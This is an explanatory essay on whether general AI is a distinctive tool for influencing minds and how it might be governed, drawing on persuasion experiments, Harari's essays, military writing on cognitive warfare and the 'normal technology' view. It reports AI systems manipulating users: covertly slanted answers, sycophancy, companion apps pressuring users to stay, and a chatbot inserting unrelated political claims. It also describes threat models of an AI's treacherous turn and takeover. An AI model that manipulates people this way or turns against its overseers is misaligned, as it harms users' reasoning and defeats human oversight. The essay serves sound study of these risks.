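# Is general AI a distinctive tool for influencing minds, and how should it be governed?

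## What counts as influencing minds, and what would make AI distinctive

General AI is artificial intelligence that handles many kinds of task, as today's large chat models do. The same system can draft letters, write software, explain a tax form and keep a lonely person company. Because it works in ordinary language and can hold millions of conversations at once, it could also influence what people believe, want and decide. Some people call it a new weapon against human minds, comparable to nuclear arms. Others see it as another information technology, like print, broadcasting and social media. Still others think the danger lies with the few companies whose assistants people rely on. These views would lead to very different laws, and testing them against the evidence requires clear terms.

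The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes general-purpose AI systems as programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data, rather than following hand-written instructions as older software did. Developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which gives it broad knowledge. This stage is called pre-training. In post-training, they shape how the model behaves by rewarding some kinds of answer and penalising others, often based on people's ratings. They then build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system built around the model GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Such products usually also include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see.

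The late stages matter most for influence on minds. A supplier (the company that builds or runs the AI system people talk to) can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, which changes the answers for every user. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Cognitive influence is the broadest term and covers any deliberate or built-in effect on what people believe, want or decide. Persuasion is changing a belief or behaviour through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is unfair persuasion, which works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) draws roughly these distinctions and calls the fair kind "rational persuasion".

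A doctor wants a reluctant patient to start a drug for high blood pressure. If she shows him the trial results, including side effects, and he agrees because the evidence is sound, she has persuaded him rationally. If she lets him see that she will be upset with him for refusing, and he gives in to stay on good terms, she has manipulated him. If she tells him his last reading was much worse than it was, she has deceived him, which is a kind of manipulation that plants a false belief. If she refuses to sign a form he needs to keep his job until he takes the drug, she has coerced him, and his reasoning plays little part because she has taken away the alternatives. If she has the pharmacy fill the prescription automatically unless he cancels it, she has nudged him by changing how the choice is arranged while leaving every option open. The manipulation example goes back to a 1986 book on informed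 consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses.

Nudges, such as the way a surgeon frames a risk, are the contested case. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Defenders say the surgeon has to use one framing or the other, so choosing deliberately is not wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who shoves his rival for a job out of the closing doors.

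Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation either. Some accounts define it as influence that bypasses reason, typically because it is hidden. Others define it as trickery that leads someone into a faulty belief or an unwarranted emotion. A third group defines it as pressure that falls short of coercion. Only the pressure account clearly covers the intimidated patient, because nobody has tricked him and he can see exactly what is going on. With AI, a chatbot that misstates a statistic is using trickery, while a companion app that pleads with its user not to log off is using pressure, and a rule written for one could easily fail to cover the other.

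In practice, people also mix fair and foul means. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client about their body in the same session. AI adds a less familiar mixture. Experimenters often instruct models to persuade by supplying information, which seems fair, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones.

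### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that influence can do. Process harm happens when someone's reasoning is bypassed or undermined, whatever the result. Outcome harm happens when the person ends up worse off. Either can occur without the other. If the intimidated patient takes his pill and it prevents a stroke, he has suffered process harm but benefited from the outcome. If an honest doctor convinces him with good evidence and the pill triggers an allergy nobody knew about, he has suffered only outcome harm. Many philosophers treat manipulation as wrong in itself but allow that other considerations, such as saving a life, can outweigh the wrong.

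The distinction between process and outcome matters in practice. Outcomes depend on the person. Advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. The process leaves traces in the transcript, so a developer can look for it before releasing a model. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a language model to check responses for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. They separately measured whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. How often the cues appeared did not consistently predict how many people changed. A regulator who looks for cues would therefore catch different cases from one who waits for harm. The European Union's AI Act leans towards the focus on harm.

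### Four routes to a mind

Researchers have mostly studied one route, one-to-one conversation with a persuasive aim. A campaign, a charity or a fraudster instructs a model to win someone over, and the model answers each objection as it comes up. El-Sayed and colleagues treat generative AI as a new kind of risk partly because of this back-and-forth, the length of the exchanges and the lack of human review for most of them. Political campaigns and covert operations reportedly hold such text conversations already, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. This route only works if the target agrees to talk.

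Mass-produced content needs no such agreement, because people come across the posts, articles or comments a model has written while reading something else. This suits influence operations, which are organised and often covert campaigns to change what a population believes or does. AI makes the writing nearly free, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

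An assistant can also influence users through ordinary answers, when they ask for help with something and the reply favors one side. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, open with that episode and then test a subtler version. For eight weeks, their assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, but only when the conversation gave it a natural opening. Answers can also be slanted without anyone intending it, because training on users' approval can reward flattery and agreement. A model that always agrees with its user strengthens whatever the user already believed.

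The slowest route is long attachment to a companion. The influence comes from the bond, since people who feel understood may confide more and act on the advice they get. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots and seldom through companion apps. To isolate the effect of a model's warmth, the researchers adjusted its internal activations to make it warmer or colder by measured amounts, then had participants talk to it every weekday for four weeks. Attachment to the warm versions grew even as their appeal faded. Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of the companion service Character.AI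 to lower well-being about a year later, but only 439 of 1,182 participants returned for the second survey. Participants were also not randomly assigned, so the link may exist because unhappy people kept using it more.

The routes differ in who could be held responsible for the influence. An outside party is usually using AI to influence other people when a chatbot is persuasive or posts appear in large numbers. If an assistant's answers favor one side, or an AI companion discourages users from leaving, the influence comes from the product itself, and the supplier is the obvious party to hold responsible.

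### Four claims inside the word "distinctive"

The question of whether AI is a distinctive tool for influencing minds is too vague to test. It combines four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

One way AI could be distinctive is by being more persuasive per contact than a skilled person. The comparison has to be with skilled people because campaigns can already hire them, so a chatbot that only beats random strangers would add little. Testing this means giving both the same topics and the same kind of audience. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with champion debaters and professional canvassers, and found that the AI was more persuasive in text.

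Another is that AI is cheaper and reaches further. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) puts the computing cost of a persuasive conversation at about five cents. Finding someone willing to talk is the expensive part, and one estimate that includes advertising is $3.68 per conversation. If each conversation moves the vote by five percentage points, a campaign gains one vote per twenty conversations, at about $74 per vote. A conservative figure for conventional campaigning is $100 per vote, based on spending $50 per thousand people reached and gaining one vote per 2,000. AI's cost advantage is therefore modest, and the AI figure assumes that conversations in real campaigns work as well as those with survey participants.

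A different claim is that the harmful use of AI cannot be separated from its ordinary use. A tutor who finds the right explanation for a pupil has much the same skill as a salesman who finds the right pitch for a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that measures against manipulation will probably also curtail educational, emotional and commercial uses. But it matters whether the two are inseparable in what the model can do or in what is done with it. Nobody can make a bread knife that is unable to cut people, yet courts can easily tell cooking from assault. If manipulation by AI is like that, rules about conduct can work even though rules about the tool cannot.

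The final claim is that AI concentrates influence in few hands. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underpin applications in health care, finance and education. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways this could concentrate power. The richest users might get the most capable systems, or everyone might have equal access but suppliers would still gain power because they decide which positions their models will generate arguments for. Other forces work against concentration. Cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a large rival, and anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model without asking its developer. The claim about concentration also does not depend on the one about strength, because an assistant no more persuasive than a decent canvasser would still be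 something new if a billion people got their answers from it.

### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most of the evidence on how strongly AI persuades comes from one kind of experiment, and its results are easy to misread. In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to talk with an AI instructed to persuade, a human persuader, or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants did not learn whether their partner was human. Afterwards they rated the proposal again.

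Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a reliable difference at the end comes from the conversation. The control group also corrects for the fact that people often answer the same question differently the second time, for no particular reason. Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 53 among those who talked with the persuasive AI, and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The percentage-point shift is then 13 minus 2, or 11.

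The meaning of a persuasion study's result depends on what the control group did. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the control group watched an unrelated video or browsed a blank page. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that already favoured one side. They were comparing AI with slanted reading material, so AI could have a large total effect even if the gap between the groups were small.

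An average shift of 11 points does not mean that 11% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 11 points, or one person in nine might have swung from total opposition to total support while the rest stayed put. Someone who goes from 20 to 31 is still opposed. Researchers therefore have to count changes of side separately. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of those who began as opponents and talked with AI ended up as supporters. That figure is not adjusted for people who would have crossed the midpoint of the scale between the two ratings anyway.

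The choice of units also changes how large an effect looks. Velez and colleagues ended their field experiment with a single, openly persuasive conversation and reported its effect as 0.36 standard deviations, which measures the shift relative to the spread of people's answers. On their five-point scale that was 0.49 of a point, which would be about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When they treated one question as a yes-or-no ballot, the same conversation moved 21% of the vote. The ballot figure is larger partly because they counted neutral answers as votes against, so a small step from neutral to mild support counted as a changed vote.

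These experiments also measure the effect of a persuasive conversation on people who are paid to have it. To estimate the effect on a population, researchers have to multiply this effect by the share of people who would ever have such a conversation, which can be low. In the stealth part of the study by Velez and colleagues, some participants had an assistant that was instructed to argue about basic income. For 40% of them, the subject never came up, even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage it.

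The measured effects also fade with time. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to rate their views again, five to ten months after the conversation, and most of the shift had disappeared. The shift that remained suggests that the method captured some real change in opinion, since people who moved the slider only to please a researcher would have little reason to report the same view months later.

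## The view that general AI is a new weapon against minds

People who call general AI a weapon against minds fear the collapse or capture of a whole society, while persuasion experiments measure how much a conversation changes one person's mind. They base their case mostly on history and military theory. The best-known version is an essay that Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, published in The Economist in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared.

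### Harari's argument

In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, Harari argues that almost all culture consists of language. Human rights, for example, come from the stories people told and the laws they wrote, not from DNA. More than 90% of money is only digital information on computers, and it keeps its value because people believe what bankers and finance ministers say about it. Print and radio spread such stories, but a human being always had to make them up. AI can now make them up too, which is why Harari says it has hacked civilisation's operating system.

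He describes several ways this could change minds. AI could mass-produce political content, fake news and even scripture. Followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, already revere a set of anonymous online messages, and a future cult might revere messages written by AI. Online arguments could become one-sided, because a bot can keep adjusting its messages until they persuade people, but nobody can talk it out of its declared opinions. People might also come to rely on a single AI adviser, or "oracle", for news and shopping, and have little reason to look anywhere else.

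Harari emphasizes intimacy most, calling it the most efficient weapon in politics. He cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who publicly claimed in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and lost his job over it. Harari thinks the claim was probably false, but he is more interested in Lemoine's willingness to risk a lucrative job for a chatbot, and he asks what else people might do for one.

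Harari writes that countries rebuilt the international order after 1945 because nuclear technology could physically destroy civilisation, and that they now face AI, a new "weapon of mass destruction" whose target is the mental and social world. He considers AI worse in one respect, because it can make stronger AI, while nuclear bombs cannot invent stronger bombs.

Step by step, the argument runs like this:

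1. Large societies depend on shared stories, which language carries, and on trust between people who may never meet.
2. AI can produce language, and the feeling of intimacy, at will.
3. It can do so for everyone at once, and it can help to build stronger versions of itself.
4. So AI can break a society, or steer it, without physical force.

To break a society, an attacker only has to make people stop believing each other, whereas steering one requires moving millions of people in a chosen direction and keeping them there. Harari's 2023 essay is mainly about breaking. He argues that democracy is a conversation, which ends when people cannot tell whether they are talking to a human being. He therefore wants safety checks before release, as with new drugs, and would begin with a law that makes AI disclose that it is AI.

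### From tool to agent

In 2023 Harari still called the new systems "tools", but by the following year he thought the word was a mistake. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview from before the 2024 American election, he said that every earlier technology left the decisions to people. Whoever invents an atom bomb decides which cities to bomb, he said, whereas AI begins to make such decisions itself, including which new AI to develop.

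Harari has repeated the point throughout 2026. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) transcribes a January session at the World Economic Forum in which he compared AI to a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. He predicted that most of the words in people's minds would soon come from a machine, and compared AI systems to immigrants whose loyalty would probably lie with a company or government in China or the United States. In July he told Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, that an AI weapon could invent a new weapon. By October, in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he was rejecting all comparisons with the atom bomb and the printing press because, he said, people usually make them to play down the danger. He advised using existing AI for medicine and transport but not racing to build superintelligence,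 or AI more intelligent than people.

This newer argument conflicts with the idea that AI is a weapon. A weapon does what its owner wants, so other countries can deter, bargain with or try to disarm the owner. An agent with its own aims is more like an army that might mutiny, which a treaty between owners does little to prevent. Harari uses both images. GZERO Media's *AI is a “social weapon of mass destruction” to humanity* describes a conversation in which he used the phrase quoted in the title and also called AI the first technology that can take power away from people. Yet most of the dangers in his 2023 essay could come from AI that obeys its owner, such as a campaign that floods voters with fake friends.

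Harari has also become more specific about who is at risk. In 2023 he warned that unregulated AI would ruin democracies and benefit autocrats. Later, in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he said that dictatorships are far more vulnerable to a takeover by algorithms. In a dictatorship, an AI has to win over only one person, and Harari thinks paranoid rulers are easy to manipulate. In the United States, an AI that manipulated the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media. The two claims are compatible if AI mainly threatens democracies with chaos and dictatorships with takeover. But they imply that courts and a free press offer some protection against this weapon, which they don't offer against a nuclear bomb.

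### Phantasmal war

Military writers have taken the idea further. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an essay from the US Marine Corps University's press, is about a system that does not yet exist and would greatly exceed people in every relevant kind of thinking. Zweibelson expects it within a decade. He argues that nuclear weapons only do what their designers built them to do, whereas a superhuman AI could change its own purpose, perhaps without its operators noticing.

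Western military theory mostly assumes that a country wins by defeating the enemy's army and so breaking the population's will to fight. In what Zweibelson calls phantasmal war, the attacker uses AI to distort the population's shared sense of reality directly. People can no longer tell fact from fiction, so they can't understand that a war is going on. Soldiers' motivation depends on that shared reality too, so the attacker can win without defeating an army in battle. Zweibelson believes such a collapse of meaning would do more damage than a nuclear attack.

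He illustrates this with a story set in 2030. China announces that it has a superhuman AI and intends to take Taiwan. Drone swarms launch and Taiwan's infrastructure starts to fail. As American forces move into position, the Taiwanese begin telling their own leaders to stand down, and almost overnight 80% of them no longer want to resist. The only pattern outsiders can find is that the remaining 20% seem to rarely use computers or certain social media devices, because of age, disability or poverty.

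Zweibelson takes two further ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). One is the "singleton", which in Zweibelson's account is a single AI that takes over running a society and then expands to control civilisation. The other is the "treacherous turn", when an AI that has seemed cooperative stops acting cooperatively. Zweibelson thinks a singleton would not have to seize power, because it could probably persuade some nations to hand over their government, though he notes that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, dismisses the idea that any government would agree.

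The essay offers little evidence about AI's effect on minds. Zweibelson himself says that AI cannot produce phantasmal conflict today. In his Taiwan story, the population changes its mind without any clear explanation of how. Much of the arsenal he lists, such as cyberattacks, financial crashes and paralysed infrastructure, has little to do with belief and would harm a country whatever its citizens think. In the opening scenario, an American and a Chinese AI destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, and the only persuasion required is to get the American system put in control of the country's defences.

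He draws his policies from the nuclear age. He wants democracies to contain sensitive AI technology and to use sanctions and export controls on chips to keep China and Russia behind. He also raises the possibility of a non-proliferation regime, which would have to exist before anyone builds the system. He thinks the race is dangerous even before anyone wins it, because a nuclear power that saw a rival about to succeed might strike first.

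### What armies mean by the cognitive domain

NATO and the Chinese military are working on attacks against minds with existing technology. In NATO's *Cognitive Warfare* (2025), the alliance's Chief Scientist defines cognitive warfare by its goal, which is to "exploit facets of cognition to disrupt, undermine, influence, or modify human decision-making". The definition allows any means and covers civilians as well as soldiers. A forged report that makes a commander misread a battle would qualify, and so would a campaign that makes citizens distrust an election. The document does not state NATO's official position, but it draws on 20 research activities involving more than 200 experts from 26 allied and partner countries.

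NATO has long used the term "psychological operations" for planned communication meant to influence people's perceptions and behaviour. The Chief Scientist distinguishes cognitive warfare from these older activities in several ways. Psychological operations address approved audiences and pursue specific objectives, while cognitive warfare may have no particular audience. The attacker may not know what behaviour will result and may simply want chaos, short of armed conflict. Cognitive warfare also combines many kinds of action and is not solely a military matter. The Chief Scientist treats AI as only one of several aids, alongside big data, neurobiology and biotechnology. This position is more modest than Harari's because it presents AI as a way to make an existing kind of attack more effective.

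The People's Liberation Army, China's military, treats the mind as a domain of war alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Its "cognitive domain operations" aim to shape narratives, wear down public morale, manipulate social cohesion and influence elites' decisions, in both peacetime and war. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines what the army wants from AI, using more than 9,000 of its public requests for bids from 2023 and 2024. The researchers translated the documents with a language model, then read a large share by hand.

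One request describes an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library. Operators could then swap faces and heads in existing footage or generate new scenes with synthetic voices. Another is for a large language model that would collect information from across the internet and analyse the targets of cognitive operations in depth. The army also wanted a platform with many simulated agents for practising social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away secrets or weakening security. Another system would map online communities, including their hierarchies and social ties, to show how a message spreads and how opinion changes. For defence, the army asked for four models that detect deepfakes.

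These documents show what the army wanted, not what it has. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign of experimentation. Classified projects are missing, and the researchers did not count how many requests fell into each category. The requests they describe for cognitive operations would help with familiar propaganda tasks, such as choosing targets, faking footage and predicting how a story will spread. None involves anything like Harari's mass-produced intimacy. China also still uses physical force to influence minds, and its naval drills and blockade rehearsals are part of the effort to convince the Taiwanese that resistance is futile.

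One request was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, inside China's borders. That lends some support to an objection by the economist Pierre Lemieux, published in May 2023 on Econlib, an economics website. Harari wants the state to protect people from AI. Lemieux thought this was a tragic illusion, because a state that controlled AI would use it against disobedient citizens. He expected less danger if individuals, companies and decentralised governments could all share the technology. His alternative has an obvious drawback, since fraudsters and hostile armies would share it too. But he identifies a real problem with calling AI a weapon, because people usually expect the government to take charge of weapons.

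### From fluent language to control

Harari's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises unless whoever produces the most fluent language, or the most of it, gains power over what people believe and do. He came close to stating this assumption at Davos, where he said that if laws are made of words, AI will take over the legal system, and likewise books and religion. But laws also need authority. A chatbot can draft a flawless statute, but nobody has to obey it until a legislature passes it. The same applies to Harari's example of money. Anyone can write a convincing announcement that interest rates are falling, but it would move markets only if people believed it came from the central bank, which could deny it within minutes.

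Getting people to listen is another difficulty. A reader called MarkW wrote under Lemieux's post that "Attention is scarce, not text". Millions of people already produce political content for free, and he saw no reason why a bot's would find an audience. Another reader, Dylan, recalled that Tony Blair had made him waver over the invasion of Iraq when George W. Bush could not. MarkW replied that Blair was famous and powerful, and that an invented person with an English accent could not have done the same.

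Dylan had a better example in "wrong number" scams, in which a stranger sends a text apparently by mistake and then chats for weeks or months before asking for money. Enough people reply to make this profitable even with human labour, and a chatbot could do the chatting for almost nothing while remembering everything the victim has told it. So machines can win some people's attention, but someone who wants to steer a country needs a large part of the population, far more than the few victims in every thousand that a fraudster needs. Persuasion experiments produced far smaller shifts than the one in Zweibelson's story, and they mostly faded within months.

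The argument holds up better as an account of how a society might break. MarkW predicted that everybody would stop answering the phone if bots began calling people in large numbers, and he pointed out that many publications had closed their comment sections because trolls and bots overwhelmed them. Harari could accept both points. People would protect themselves from persuasion by giving up places where strangers can talk to each other, even if the bots changed nobody's mind. How much a society can lose in this way is unclear. Many people already ignore calls from unknown numbers and still trust their friends, doctors and newspapers. Ignoring those calls is a real loss, but it falls well short of the annihilation Harari warned of in 2023.

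### Is cognitive warfare only propaganda renamed?

Twentieth-century governments dropped leaflets on enemy troops and broadcast to enemy civilians, and a sceptic might say that cognitive warfare is the same thing under a grander name. NATO's Chief Scientist partly agrees, writing in a report that cognitive warfare is not new and tracing it back to Sun Tzu, the Chinese strategist of the fifth century BC who advised generals to confuse the enemy. The new term differs from "psychological operations" mainly in being looser, since it doesn't require an approved audience or a fixed objective. If any means will do, a rumour, a hostile editorial and a power cut could all count as attacks. A term that broad is of little use for deciding what to forbid, and it could tempt a government to treat ordinary dissent as enemy action.

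New media have also damaged societies before. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* recounts that Harari's *Nexus* partly blames the printing press for the European witch hunts of about 1500 to 1700, because it spread stories of a vast Satanic conspiracy widely across the continent. This example supports his claim that words can wreck communities, but gives less support to the claim that AI is unlike anything before it, because the presses made no decisions and invented no stories.

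Defenders of the term reply that speed, scale and personal tailoring have changed. Propagandists once had to choose between reach and personal contact. A radio station could reach millions of people, but it broadcast the same words to all of them and could not answer their objections. A missionary or a confidence trickster could adapt to each listener and answer doubts, but only for a few people a day. General AI removes most of that trade-off, because it can tailor a separate conversation to each person using what it has learned about them. The Chinese requests for detailed analysis of targets suggest that at least one army sees the value of this. NATO similarly attributes the return of cognitive warfare to technology that now lets adversaries reach large parts of a population.

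This is a good answer to the charge of mere renaming. Building trust with a stranger used to take weeks of someone's working time. If it now takes almost none, an attacker can try it on people who would never have been worth the effort. The attacker still gains only if people listen, and a foreign army's bots have to get strangers to do that. Harari's "oracle" doesn't have to, because people open their assistants many times a day and ask what they should think or buy. But control of those answers normally lies with the company that runs the assistant, and with any government that can give that company orders, rather than with a foreign army.

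## The view that general AI is one more information technology

Harari says that people compare AI with the printing press to play down the danger. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations (an American think tank), makes a similar comparison but takes the danger seriously. In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), she asks where "artificial general intelligence" belongs among the technologies that have changed war. The conference report that accompanied her article, Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025), defines the term as a model that could match or beat human experts across a broad range of tasks and improve itself, so she is writing about a future system, not the chat models of 2025.

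Dumbacher separates kinetic technologies, which act physically, from non-kinetic ones, which act through information. Aircraft, nuclear fission and chemical weapons are kinetic, while the internet, radio frequencies and automation are not. She classes even future AI as non-kinetic. Like electricity or the first computers, it would change how information flows, and a bystander could not see anyone using it. It would have a military effect only once someone connected it to hardware or infrastructure. The Stuxnet cyberattack, for example, slowed the centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and would have had no effect without them.

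The classification matters because states have seldom cooperated more than informally on non-kinetic technologies. The harms of these technologies are intangible and their uses ambiguous, so leaders feel little urgency to give up an advantage. Dumbacher adds that people also compared earlier non-kinetic technologies with nuclear weapons, and that scholars found those comparisons misleading.

She still thinks such an AI could transform international security most acutely through information. A deepfake could reach intelligence analysts or a president's staff, but she thinks the greater danger is that civilians and leaders might stop trusting reputable sources. She also grants that AI "could contribute to changing minds". Her worry about trust is close to Harari's fear of a society in which nobody believes anyone. He could also accept her label, since his whole argument is that AI acts through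 language. They disagree about how much damage information can do without physical force, which depends largely on how people treat what they hear.

### Why people are hard to persuade

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. He starts from evolution, arguing that communication survives only if both sides benefit from it on average. If listening had done our ancestors more harm than good, they would have evolved to stop listening, much as cave animals can lose their sight.

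In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier gave the example of gazelles that jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. A sick or old gazelle can't do this, so the jump is good evidence that the gazelle would outrun the dogs. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to show them where something is, because they live among others they have little reason to trust. Humans take in far more information from each other than other apes do. Mercier thinks this was possible only because humans also became good at checking that information, and he calls the combination "open vigilance".

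People check whether a message fits what they already believe, whether the arguments for it are good, and whether the source is competent and means well. A strong argument can persuade them even when it contradicts a firm belief. In laboratory studies, people who have confidently given the wrong answer to a logic puzzle change their minds quite easily once someone shows them the correct reasoning. Mercier thinks conversations with friends and colleagues mostly work this way too. With modern media, however, people receive many messages, often can't tell where they come from, and can't argue with the senders, so it makes sense to ignore most of what they disagree with. As a result, they reject true claims more often than they accept false ones. People who believe that an American election was stolen, for example, have also heard the accurate account somewhere and rejected it.

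*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) uses this psychology to argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. Its best evidence comes from campaigns, which try harder than almost anyone to change minds. An analysis of 40 field experiments in the United States estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Another experiment showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout. Commercial advertising also has weak effects, with a 1% increase in a company's advertising budget typically raising its sales by about 0.1%.

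Simon and Altay also argue that better fakes add little, because people judge a video partly by who shares it. A blurry phone clip from the BBC will have more impact than a flawless one from a stranger, and AI can hardly make the stranger more trustworthy. A larger supply of falsehoods doesn't create many new believers either, since the people who consume misinformation mostly go looking for it, and the internet already has more than they can read.

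This evidence is strong on political advertising, but the field experiments measured only the effect of adding a campaign's messages to a contest in which voters already hear from both sides. They can't show what would happen if one source supplied most of what a person knew. People who detect most lies can also still be deceived by a few. A reviewer of Mercier's book at the blog Traditions of Conflict accepts that people are not gullible but doubts that successful deception is therefore rare.

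Mass persuasion also works very well when people trust the source. When Queen Elizabeth II died, nearly everyone who heard the news believed it at once. Simon and Altay thought people did not yet trust AI this much, because in a 2024 survey only 27% trusted it for political information and 7% used it for this. They expected trust to grow as the systems improved and more people used them. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that by August 2026 millions of people were using chatbots to look up election information. Low trust and low use therefore protect people from AI persuasion less than they did.

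### Earlier scares about mass manipulation

Simon and Altay see the alarm about AI as part of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which each new medium provokes an overreaction. When radio spread, people feared it would centralise information and allow mass manipulation of public opinion. People later predicted that Photoshop would make it impossible to tell a real photograph from a fake. But people learned to question pictures and care more about where they came from, and photographs remained useful as evidence.

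Radio is a harder case than this suggests, because dictatorships did use it. Mercier counts Nazi propaganda among the failures of mass persuasion in the summary of *Not Born Yesterday*, a talk for the University of New England. But a regime that bans opposition newspapers and jails its critics can have a great deal of political control even if its propaganda is weak.

The scare that most resembles the current one followed the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election in 2016. Many people credited both results partly to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used personal data to target voters. The method, microtargeting, sends people messages designed to appeal to their particular traits or interests. Researchers have since found that targeted political advertising has small effects at best, which vary with context. In American experiments, the benefit of targeting tailed off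 once it used more than a few personal attributes. Campaigns have also used the method less than the stories suggest, since most spending on targeted ads relies on a single criterion, such as gender. Voters can dislike a message that seems to draw on too much information about them, especially if it comes from a party they don't support.

None of this shows what effect Cambridge Analytica's work had in 2016, and a small effect can matter in a close vote. But it is evidence against the idea that a detailed profile lets a campaign control a voter. Fears about personalised AI messages rest on much the same idea, and Simon and Altay found little evidence that personalising them makes them more persuasive.

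AI fakes made up a small part of the misinformation that researchers found around the 2024 elections, despite earlier fears about deepfakes. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, had called AI fakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, as Calvet-Bademunt recounts. There were some real attempts, such as a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting and reached up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire. But in India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. Researchers confirmed 16 viral cases during the British general election, and Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the election misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms. Most people who wanted to deceive voters still lied without using AI or put false captions on old pictures.

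These counts cover material that spread from person to person, and fact-checkers can't see what a chatbot tells someone in private. Simon and Altay acknowledge that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) warn against mistaking the quiet of 2024 for stability.

Society's eventual adaptation to a technology doesn't help the people harmed in the meantime, such as those accused of witchcraft while Europe was adjusting to printing. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, includes printing among the great disruptions that new institutions eventually absorbed, but he also notes that it helped set off the Reformation and that governing it took decades.

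### Treating AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a policy programme on the comparison with older technologies. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and they reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor.

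Narayanan and Kapoor expect general AI's economic effects to take decades, because a new invention changes little until people build products from it and organisations learn to use those products. Factory owners saw little gain from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around it, nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar gap in AI use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

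This argument is more reassuring about jobs than about influence, because people can ask a chatbot which party has the better housing policy without any organisation first changing how it works. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI either, so their case on deliberate misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up.

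Their main prediction about influence is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Many laboratory tests ask people only whether they believe a claim, which requires no sacrifice. In another test, participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded experts on policy questions, but this does not refute the prediction, because participants only had to move a slider on a screen, which also requires no sacrifice.

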